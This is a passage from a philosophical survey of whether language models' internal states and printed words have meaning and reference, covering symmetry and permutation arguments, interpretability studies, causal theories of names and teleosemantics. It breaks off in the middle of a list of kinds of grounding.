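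But the definition doesn't explain how anything inside a system gives its states this content, so an internalist still needs a theory of how structure does that. The definition assumes a thinker who can consider a complete description of a world and draw the rational conclusion. The description must also use words that aren't open to Twin Earth arguments, and something has to determine what those words mean.

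### Meaning as a role among other states

According to conceptual-role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to AI in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller had imagined an octopus that listens to two islanders talking over an undersea cable. It learns which signals usually follow which and can eventually take over one side of the conversation, but it couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on text was in the same position and so had no access to meaning.

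Piantadosi and Hill object to the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it might apply to. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as one. Something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because a change in what counts as payment carries over to stamps. Likewise, few people can say what force and mass ultimately are, but F = ma connects the two with acceleration, and thoughts that use it aren't meaningless.

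If this is right, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states are related to find out whether it has meanings. Its training objective and architecture don't show this. Piantadosi and Hill mention evidence that the relations are often the right ones. For example, researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words correspond. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to contain many clues to conceptual roles because it was written by people whose concepts have those roles, just as the Moon's movements contain clues to the law of gravity.

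Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but not that relations between concepts are sufficient for it. "Perpetual motion machine" has no referent, but it is built from words that do apply to something, and letters and payments are things people handle. They partly accept this, treating reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role that matters for "water" but not for every word. However, they also say that the right relationships are enough to determine reference, and that claim can be tested with a very small structure.

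### Four states and four colours

Suppose a system has four internal states, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring so that each is similar to its two neighbours and unlike the state opposite. The colours red, yellow, green and blue form a ring in the same way. The states can be matched to the colours in eight ways that keep neighbours next to each other, so these similarities alone do not determine which colour each state represents.

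A can be any of the four colours, and B must then be one of that colour's two neighbours. C must be opposite A, and D gets the remaining colour. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 ways of pairing four states with four colours. The ring rules out two thirds of the possibilities, but it doesn't narrow down the colour of any single state. A is red in two of the eight matchings, yellow in two, green in two and blue in two.

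The problem is that the ring is symmetric, so turning it or flipping it over leaves it unchanged. Logic has a similar symmetry, because swapping TRUE and FALSE turns AND into OR, as with the electronic gate described earlier. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the appropriate way, but this role identifies the symbol as AND only if something already distinguishes TRUE from FALSE.

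An irregular structure removes this choice. Suppose the distances around the ring are 1 from A to B, 2 from B to C, 3 from C to D and 4 from D back to A, and the colours are spaced in the same way, starting from red. Then only one matching preserves the distances, and it pairs A with red.

If the states represent colours at all, A has to be red. But the states would match four towns on a circular road just as well, if the towns were 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometres apart. Breaking the symmetry therefore tells us which colour a state stands for only if we already know that it stands for a colour.

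The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can match any four objects, such as chairs, to A, B, C and D however we like, and then define a relation that holds between two chairs exactly when their matched states are neighbours. Under that relation, the chairs have the structure of the ring. So if any relation is allowed, when we learn that some things have a certain structure, we learn little more than how many there are.

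Putnam's permutation argument applies the same idea to language. Suppose "the Rhine" refers to the Rhône and "the Rhône" to the Rhine. To compensate, let "flows through Basel" be true of a thing just when the thing it was swapped with flows through Basel. "The Rhine flows through Basel" is then about the Rhône, and it is still true, because the Rhône was swapped with a river that does flow through Basel. In symbols, let s be the swap, which leaves everything except the two rivers where it was, and let each predicate F become F\*, where

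F\*(x) is true exactly when F(s(x)) is true.

If a name used to refer to a, it now refers to s(a). Since s(s(a)) = a, F\*(s(a)) is true exactly when F(a) was. If we reinterpret every word this way, every sentence a model could print keeps its truth value, and every valid inference from one sentence to another stays valid. So neither the relations among the sentences nor their truth can show that "Rhine" means the Rhine.

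These interpretations may seem contrived, since nobody uses "flows through Basel" so strangely and the relation between the chairs exists only because someone defined it. Internalists could therefore allow only natural relations, such as similarity in hue or distance in space. This restriction rules out the chairs but not the towns, because distance along a road is at least as natural as similarity between colours. It also doesn't rule out the duplicate Rhine, which stands in exactly the same natural relations to its surroundings as ours does.

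Internalists can also reply that four states are too few. A language model has an enormous number of states, related in very irregular ways, and perhaps hardly anything in the world except their real subject matter fits that pattern. This is a reasonable point about coincidental matches, and it makes the degree of ambiguity an empirical question.

### Measuring the ambiguity

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes a measure. His interest is in consciousness. A computer can read the same string of bits as a picture or as music, but if experience depends only on the brain, a brain state that is an experience of a red square can't equally be one of a green triangle. He defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy of its possible interpretations I:

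H(I|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

The outer sum runs over representations and the inner one over interpretations. The result is the average number of bits someone would still need to learn the content after seeing the representation. In the regular ring, each state is equally likely to be any of four colours, so the ambiguity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the irregular ring, the ambiguity is zero if colours are the only candidates. If the four towns are as likely as the colours, it rises to 1 bit, and each additional domain that fits raises it further.

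Lässig trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Each network had 784 input units (one per pixel), two middle layers of 50 units each, and ten output units (one per digit). He trained 1,000 in the ordinary way and 1,000 with dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training (here 20% of those in the middle layers). He left another 1,000 untrained.

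He then shuffled a network's output units and tried to work out which digit each stood for, using only the weights. He computed how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of output units, which gave a ten-by-ten table. He averaged the tables of five networks for which he knew each unit's digit, then compared this average with a test network's table under all 3,628,800 possible orders of its units. He took the order that fit best as the answer. He also trained a separate decoder network to identify the digits.

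| Training of the networks | Units identified by best fit | Units identified by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Ordinary | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The two kinds of trained network were almost equally good at recognizing digits, so we can't tell from a network's performance how ambiguous its structure is. Complete ignorance about which of ten digits is meant would be an ambiguity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Applied to the best-fit accuracies, Lässig's method gives an ambiguity of zero for the networks with dropout and at most about 2.9 bits for the ordinary ones.

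His results show the symmetry problem. When he used only two output units from the dropout networks, the best fit did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is the same in both directions. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as he added units.

In another experiment, a decoder estimated how far an input unit's pixel lay from the centre of the image, and accounted for up to 84% of the variation in that distance. Lässig describes this as decoding spatial position, but distance is only part of position, since pixels on the left and right edges can be equally far from the centre.

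The larger difficulty is that Lässig's method was given the domain in advance: the output units stood for digits, and it only had to work out which was which. In the ring example, this amounts to being given that the states are colours. Lässig acknowledges that he measured H(I|R, C) and not H(I|R), where C is the context, including the kind of data and what the decoder was supposed to find. The zero therefore answers the problem of symmetry but not the problem of the towns.

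He thinks this limitation is practical, not fundamental. A decoder identified from the output weights whether a network had learned from handwritten digits or from pictures of clothes, with 99.8% accuracy for networks with dropout and 84.3% for ordinary ones. Perhaps a universal decoder, trained on networks of many kinds, could infer the whole context from the structure. But even a very good one would have to learn from networks whose subject matter people already knew because they had chosen the training data. A decoder could also read off content reliably in our world even if structure didn't determine it, just as a doctor can recognize a mosquito bite from the skin alone. And it could never distinguish a network trained beside our Rhine from its duplicate on the other planet.

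### Correspondences that a system uses

For a language model, language itself is always a rival candidate for what the internal structure represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that the activations for colour words in several models have a structure somewhat like that of the colours. For example, "violet" and "turquoise" tend to be about as far apart in the model as violet and turquoise are to the eye. This is a structural correspondence, a matching of internal states to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the model may depend only on a correspondence with the statistics of those words and match the colours as a side effect.

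Williams agrees that correspondences are too easy to find for their mere existence to give a state content. Drawing on work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he proposes that a system must exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions.

One condition is that the system's processing must respond to the internal relations. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and someone could match their shades to things in the environment, but nothing in the brain reacts to the shades. This condition is close to Mallory's requirement that some operation use the distances between activations. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some language models name a country's capital partly by adding a certain vector to an activation. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while a model was about to print "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention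 had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. Still, it suggests that the models compute with the relation between a country and its capital.

The other condition is that the system's success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the structure outside it. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match would not help the frog catch flies. In rats, by contrast, certain brain cells are active in particular places, and the connections between these cells mirror which places are next to each other. According to several models of how rats plan a route, the rat uses this pattern of connections to find a short way to its goal, and it would get lost if the pattern were wrong.

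This condition gives researchers a way to test whether a model's performance depends more on how well its activations match the world or on how well they match text. They could adjust the activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the pairs that occur together most often in text, and see which change improves performance more. These pairs can differ, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Yida Chen and colleagues did part of such an experiment in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that corresponded to the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only a little. The result suggests that the models' output depends on something that matches geography.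 But as Williams notes, the researchers didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activations matched the statistics of words.

Williams doesn't claim that any language model has passed the full test, only that dealing exclusively in text doesn't make passing impossible. What counts as passing also depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model that answered "Warsaw" would now fail at naming the capital but still succeed at predicting what people write, even though nothing inside it had changed. Williams thinks the model's training history determines which of these tasks it has.

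So requiring a system to use a correspondence solves the problem of the towns. If the system's success has depended on colours, its states represent colours, however well they also fit a circular road. But this solution relies on what the system has succeeded at, which is not part of its internal structure. Two models with the same weights could have depended on different rivers for their success, and on this account their states could then represent different rivers.

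## Whether a language model's words inherit reference from ours

The case of the two models on Earth and Twin Earth relied on the assumption that a model's words refer to whatever the writers of its training texts referred to. Sceptics reject this. The people who gave us the name "Rhine" had seen the river, and many had crossed it or drunk from it, but a model trained only on text has had no contact with it. Does the word "Rhine" in its output still refer to the river? This question is only about the model's printed words, not its internal states.

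### Form without meaning

The sceptical argument is short:

1. A model trained only on text has access only to the form of words, meaning how people spell them and in what order they write them.
2. The form of a word doesn't determine what it refers to.
3. So the words that such a model produces don't refer to anything.

The second premise is hard to deny. The letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German.

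In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything without somebody to interpret them, and called this the "symbol grounding problem". He compared the computer to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. This resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that Searle wanted to know whether a computer could understand what it processes, while Harnad wanted to know what it takes for a system that manipulates symbols to be in a meaningful state.

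Bender and Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable. They argued mainly that a system can't learn what "coconut" means from form alone. The sceptic needs a further step to conclude that the octopus's word doesn't refer to coconuts, since a telegraph operator can send a message about coconuts in a language she doesn't know.

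### Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen reject the sceptic's first premise. They begin by adapting an example of Putnam's. At a picnic, some ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, although someone could read a message into their trail. Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this. His claim can be false about Peano only if his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

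Luke got the name "Peano" from an article that consisted of a single false sentence, so his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel instead. He might also assume that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but Mandelkern and Linzen note that even this could be false. If contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and later writers had given them the names we know, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

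The reply to the sceptic then has four steps:

1. Luke refers to Peano without having met him, knowing anything true about his work or being able to tell him from Gödel.
2. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A model trained on the article that Luke read got the word from the same community.
4. So the model's lack of contact with Peano is no reason to deny that its word refers to him.

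On this view, a model's training texts are more than forms because their history connects them to things. The model cannot know that history, but neither can Luke, who believes the name leads back to the man who proved incompleteness.

In another of their examples, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where a screen responds to his brainwaves and lets him exchange text with people outside. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, the false sentence about Peano. Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and is referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and presumably wants to talk about the same things as the people he writes to.

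Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model is connected to earlier uses of a word in the right way, so they claim only to have defeated one argument, not to have proved that a model's words refer. They think models are more like Luke than like the ants, since models use language in ways that seem ordinary. But fluency won't persuade a sceptic, because a system could be fluent without meaning anything.

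### Whether the link needs an intention

Luke differs from the ants in the history of his words, and also because he intends to use "Peano" for whoever other people use it for. Kripke held that anyone who takes over a name must have this intention. If Kripke was right, the second step of the reply leaves out this intention, and a model could receive the word from the right community without inheriting its reference.

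Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick and a thin version of this requirement. On the thick version, which they reject, Luke's word refers to whoever fits the beliefs he intends to express, so it would refer to Gödel. On the thin version, he only has to intend his word to refer to whatever its history in his community determines. This can't require him to think about reference or communities, because small children use names successfully and couldn't explain either. It might require some implicit sense of belonging to a group of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen don't decide whether a language model can have that sense, but they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

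In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply published in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if models had referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to earlier speakers. He doubts that either condition holds. He mainly argues against what he calls naive externalism, the idea that a word's history can determine its reference without intentions playing any role.

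His argument relies on the view that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to find a difference in their causes. If John has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan don't, it helps to know that only John had untreated syphilis. In the same way, we can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ by pointing out that only H₂O is part of our word's history. But the word's history doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every glass of water anyone has ever pointed to also contained oxygen.

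Ostertag argues that chemists don't use "water" in one consistent way, in reply to the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who keep the word for pure H₂O. A chemist who needs warm water to heat a reaction will accept the usual mixture of heavier and lighter molecules, but in an experiment that is sensitive to their weight, a request for water could mean something more specific. We would then need to explain which of the chemists' uses everyone else defers to.

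Ostertag makes a good case that history in this bare sense doesn't determine what "water" refers to, but his argument concerns how the word first got its reference. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, distinguishes fixing a word's reference from transmitting it to later speakers. Something about how people used "water" must have settled that it refers to the compound and not to one of its ingredients, but later speakers can inherit that reference without settling it again. Luke didn't have to make "Peano" refer to the whole man and not to his head, even though Peano's head was also there whenever anybody introduced him. The argument about oxygen therefore gives us no reason to treat a model differently from Luke. The requirement of an intention might give us one, because Kripke applied it to transmission.

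### Bats, boxers and credit scores

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, argues that a word has no meaning on a particular occasion unless whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Ambiguous words provide the clearest support for the first claim. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means the cricket bat. But what she said seems to be false, and if it is, her own intention determined what "bat" meant. The word's history can't settle its meaning here, because English has two words spelled "bat", one historically used for animals and the other for sports equipment.

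Hattiangadi and Schoubye think Sita can have her intention without reflecting on it. She has two concepts, one for each sort of bat, and her intention consists in the animal concept leading her to speak. They think a model has nothing comparable, because it turns the letters of "bat" into the same vector whatever the writer meant, and training teaches it only which tokens tend to occur together.

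The model starts with the same vector for both kinds of bat, but later layers revise it, as they do with "bank". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study in which Andy Coenen and colleagues examined BERT, an early transformer, and found that its revised vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for the word's different senses. So a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these states can affect what it prints next. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions, having such states seems to be at least part of having an implicit intention.

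They can reply that a cluster of vectors, like a string of letters, can be interpreted in any number of ways. But the cluster only has to determine which of two English words the model is using, because the history of that word can then determine what it refers to.

A similar answer applies to their example of the name "Muhammad". Suppose a name in a model's output refers to whatever mainly caused the model's vector for it, in this case a famous boxer. When the model gives a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name in its output will then refer to the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that assigns one referent to each name in the vocabulary, but not to a theory that also takes account of the conversation, which contains the customer's own use of his name.

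If a model's outputs are meaningless, something else must explain why people can learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and they call what readers find in it "ersatz meaning". When someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly and it prints that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly, readers think of the animal because that reading would make the answer relevant and true. But on this view there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer, so the answer itself is neither true nor false.

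### Whether words refer or people do

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject the view that a model's words refer, but they see a drawback in denying that the words are about anything. Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano and gets some facts wrong. If its "Peano" doesn't refer to anyone, someone checking the biography can't say that the wrong sentences are false, only that they are false as some reader interprets them.

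Part of their objection is about which words the argument covers. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but it is not clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to. "Here" and "us" depend on where a speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a language model isn't anywhere in the ordinary sense. Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all names and words for natural kinds, so their argument may well not cover other words. But the sceptic claimed that none of a model's words refer, and one class of exceptions is enough to refute that. Besides, if "democracy" gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, a model that learned from text may have less trouble with it than with "Peano", though "here" and "us" remain a problem.

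Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think such a model would have no philosophical significance even if it became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, and the example supports their view. The two models learned from the same sorts of shapes and write equally well, so if only one of them produces words that refer to historical figures, the reason must be where the shapes came from.

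Their deeper objection is that only people refer, not words, a view they take from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, but we treat them differently because we suspect an intention behind the message. Even "lion" doesn't refer to anything until somebody uses it in a phrase such as "that lion".

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives an example that is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of this objection. A page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and lands in a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make the copy and the machine has no intentions. Baggio and Murphy could say that, strictly speaking, the biographer, not the copy, refers to him. But then what the biographer did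 is enough to make an accidental copy about Shakespeare, and we can ask whether the writers of the training texts do the same for a model's output.

Baggio and Murphy come close to this position themselves. They suggest that when an AI system summarizes articles about electrons, its text is about electrons even though the system can't refer to them. They give up the word "reference" but keep most of what made reference worth defending, since a summary about electrons can also be wrong about them.

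### Design in place of intention

Koch accepts for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but he argues that the names they use refer anyway. He points out that Kripke's requirement can be read in several ways. A speaker might have to intend to refer to a particular person, such as Obama. It might be enough to intend to refer to whoever other people call "Obama". Or the speaker might only need to have no intention of using the name for something else, such as a pet. It is also unclear whether speakers need the intention each time they use the name or only when they learn it.

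A system without intentions automatically meets the weakest requirement. The ants meet it too, so something else must connect a language model to earlier uses of a name. Koch argues that the model's design does this. People keep using a name for the same thing because they intend to, while a language model does so because its developers built it to pick up words from its training texts and use them in the same way.

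*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that this misdescribes the training, which uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences that somebody meant. Someone might similarly count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. The essay also quotes ChatGPT's account of how it works, but this adds little, because ChatGPT says the account comes from public documents and not from insight into its own workings.

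The comparison with counting is not quite fair. Someone who counts "and" ignores everything else in the book, while training preserves much about how people use each word, including which facts they connect with which names. The essay itself says that a model with such finely adjusted probabilities has implicitly absorbed a semantics. Koch needs training to make the model's use of a name depend on how people used it, whether or not the model recognizes that they meant something.

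*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees with Koch's conclusion but derives reference from the intentions of a model's designers. A thermostat intends nothing, but its display "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true because somebody designed it to show the temperature. A bank's computer can similarly refer to particular people. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and the bank sends a message addressed to "Samuel". The name refers to only one of them, even if no employee has ever thought about either. The intentions of the programmers and the bank's staff, together with the form that one Samuel filled in, determine which one. Likewise, the designers of ChatGPT intended it to produce true and relevant sentences, and they succeeded.

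This explains why a thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it works for language models. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. If both models then print the same story, it would be odd if only the chatbot's story meant anything. The designers' general intention also leaves much undecided. They want "Peano" to refer to the right person, but their intention can't determine who that is, because they may never have heard of him. The essay suggests that a model's names work rather like detailed descriptions, which brings back the difficulty with Luke. If names worked that way, a model that had learned about Peano only from the false article would be referring to Gödel.

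The history of a name avoids this result, so designers' intentions seem better as a supplement to Koch's account than as a replacement. His account depends on the causal theory of names, and *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this reliance needlessly controversial. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), Koch defends it against an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by saying things.

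### Judging words by theories of words

Grindrod argues that to find out whether a language model uses words meaningfully, we should turn to theories of what makes words and utterances meaningful. On this view, much of the debate has used the wrong theories, because philosophers usually ask whether the model meets the conditions for having meaningful mental states. Mental states such as perceptual experiences can have content without any public language, whereas an utterance normally belongs to a language that already exists, and the speaker doesn't have to create its meaning from nothing.

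Grindrod borrows from the philosopher Emma Borg the idea that people may have needed intentions to establish a linguistic convention without needing them each time they follow it. This answers the objection that theories of linguistic content still depend on the mind, since people presumably established the conventions of English by meaning things.

He then applies two theories. In the 1980s, Gareth Evans described a name as part of a practice with two sorts of participants. Producers deal directly with the thing named, can recognize it and add new information about it. Consumers rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can still refer to him. Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers too, because they have clearly stored much of the information that goes with a name. For example, researchers found that BERT and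 GPT-2 could to some extent identify what kind of thing a name stands for, such as a person, place or organization, before any further training for the task.

This partly supports the sceptic, because a model that only reads about the Rhine depends on people who have seen the river to keep its name connected to it. Grindrod says that models are only ever consumers, but a model that also processes photographs might do some of what producers do.

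Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because several people may share a name. Grindrod leaves this requirement out. He suggests that later parts of a conversation might show which bearer of a name an earlier sentence was about, an idea he takes from the philosopher Eliot Michaelson. With this change, the theory may no longer be Evans's, since Evans used the intention to answer the question that Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise.

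Ruth Millikan's theory requires less alteration. On her view, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers. Statements, for instance, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because of its ancestry, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. The ants' trail has no such ancestry, because the usefulness of English sentences doesn't explain its shape. Grindrod argues that a model's sentence does have this ancestry, because the model learned from a vast record of people using words for their purposes, and those purposes explain why it prints a word where it does. A simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it can't pick up these purposes.

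Grindrod admits that the explanation is different for people, who don't learn to speak by analysing billions of sentences. He also doesn't fully explain how words such as "that" refer. Some philosophers deny that a speaker's intention determines what "that" refers to, but they usually appeal instead to pointing, tone of voice or what stands out in the surroundings. A language model has little or no access to any of these.

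### Names that a model makes up

On all these accounts, a model's words depend in some way on earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald develop the simplest version, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. The word "Shakespeare" has basic reference when a biographer writes it and derivative reference when it appears in a photocopy. If language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, all their words must have derivative reference.

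But language models, unlike photocopiers, write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by considering simpler programs. If a program picks single words at random from a library, each word may keep its reference, but a row of them won't be a sentence, even if it looks like one. Another program takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and replaces his name with one chosen at random. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, though perhaps nobody has thought it before. The result is meaningful because the program preserves the structure of the original sentence.

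Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's new sentences inherit their meaning if the model is sensitive to whether its training texts are intelligible. Grammatical structure isn't enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. A rough test for sensitivity to intelligibility is whether different training texts would lead the model to write differently. Models trained on intelligible text mostly write intelligible text, and would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

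Hattiangadi and Schoubye run the test differently, by imagining a language, English\*, that looks exactly like English but whose words mean quite different things. A model trained on texts in English\* would end up with the same weights and print the same sentences as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But the texts are still intelligible when their meaning changes, since speakers of English\* can understand them. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page of English\* as from a page of English that looks the same, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually keep the meaning of the original.

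Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about the person under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. But it is very unlikely that anyone had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

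They also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Both the parts and their names are new. They expected models to succeed but didn't report a test.

A defender of derivative reference could look for human intentions elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The people who rate answers during post-training might supply them. But they think that models without this training could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
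- The designers might supply them, which leads back to the two teams that built the same model for different purposes.
- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well.
- Readers might supply them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it has to explain why the same sentence means nothing when the wind writes it in sand.

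They conclude that it is simpler to say the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and they count such cases as some evidence that language models have intentions. One could also accept that a model's ordinary words refer but deny that its invented names do.

Another explanation requires less of the model. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks that language models could in principle do the same. If the words "French Revolution" and "execution" inherit their reference from their long histories, the description containing them picks out a man, and "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever fits it.

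This works as long as the description is accurate. But suppose a model wrote a similar text with several mistakes, so that the description fitted Danton better, and then answered every further question as though Starlight were Robespierre, saying for example that he came from Arras. The description would then point to Danton, even though the model's other answers pointed to Robespierre. Similarly, what Luke believed about Peano was true of Gödel, but he was still talking about Peano because of the name's history. "Marion Starlight" has no history, so if it refers to Robespierre here, the reason must lie in the model or the conversation.

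## Training history and function as sources of content

A name that a model has just invented has no earlier uses from which to inherit its reference, but the internal states that produced it have a training history. According to teleosemantic theories of content, what a state is about depends on its function. In most versions, that function comes from the selection or learning that explains why the system has the state. Philosophers developed these theories for animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply them to language models and conclude that some of the models' states are about things in the world.

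### How a frog can be wrong about a fly

When a fly passes in front of a frog, it usually triggers a certain state in the frog's brain, and this state makes the frog snap with its tongue. Teleosemantics explains in four steps why the state is about flies:

1. The state carries information about flies, because it occurs more often when a fly is there than when none is.
2. Ancestral frogs with this state caught more flies because of it, so they left more offspring.
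3. Frogs today have the state because it carried this information in their ancestors, so carrying it is the state's function.
4. When a speck of dirt triggers the state, the state fails to perform its function, and the frog misrepresents the dirt as a fly.

If correlation alone determined content, the state would be about flies-or-specks and could never be wrong, as with the bee in the earlier example. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

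A state need not be about its most frequent cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal can tolerate many false alarms about predators, because a single missed predator may kill it. Its alarm state could be about predators even if the wind caused nine alarms out of ten.

Correlation also doesn't show which link in a chain of causes a state is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a dog affects someone's brain only through reflected light and an image on the retina, so the brain state correlates with all three. They add that this difficulty affects neural network research in practice, citing a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more possible accidental correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for.

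If functions are to explain content, we have to be able to say what a function is without mentioning content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses a proposal that the philosopher Larry Wright made in the 1970s. A thing X has the function Z if

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

Most defenders of teleosemantics hold that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led to the selection of that type. A damaged pineal gland therefore still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Defenders require selection because of a problem with Wright's definition, on which a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The definition fits hearts, which animals have because hearts pump blood. But suppose a man grips a live electric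 pole. Current runs through him because he is holding the pole, and he goes on holding it because the current stops him from letting go. Wright's definition absurdly implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. The selection doesn't have to take place over generations, since several philosophers also allow functions that come from learning.

The main objection to these theories, according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not specific enough to determine a single content. Williams follows Nicholas Shea in ruling out some candidate contents. A frog snaps at small dark flying things, but its ancestors didn't survive because those things were small and dark, so "small dark thing" is ruled out. "Fly" and "nutritious object" both remain, because the flies were nutritious. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand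 more precision than a scientific explanation needs. This seems reasonable for frogs, but the imprecision matters more for a language model if the remaining candidates are the Rhine and the word "Rhine".

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) grants that natural selection can be described without mentioning representation, but argues that teleosemantics assumes a system already organized to use its states. The frog's state could be selected only because something in the frog made the tongue snap in response to it. A network with random weights has no comparable organization. Teleosemantics may therefore explain what a trained network's states are about better than it explains how a network comes to have states that are about anything.

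### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière extend Harnad's question about a computer's symbols to the vectors in a neural network, and call this the vector grounding problem. The network processes its vectors only according to their numerical values, so it isn't obvious how any of them could be about a river. "Grounding" is an ambiguous word, and they distinguish five things that researchers have meant by it:

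- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as "Paris" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations used in perception and movement, as "football" might be connected to the feeling of kicking a ball.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure that they mean the same thing by a word.
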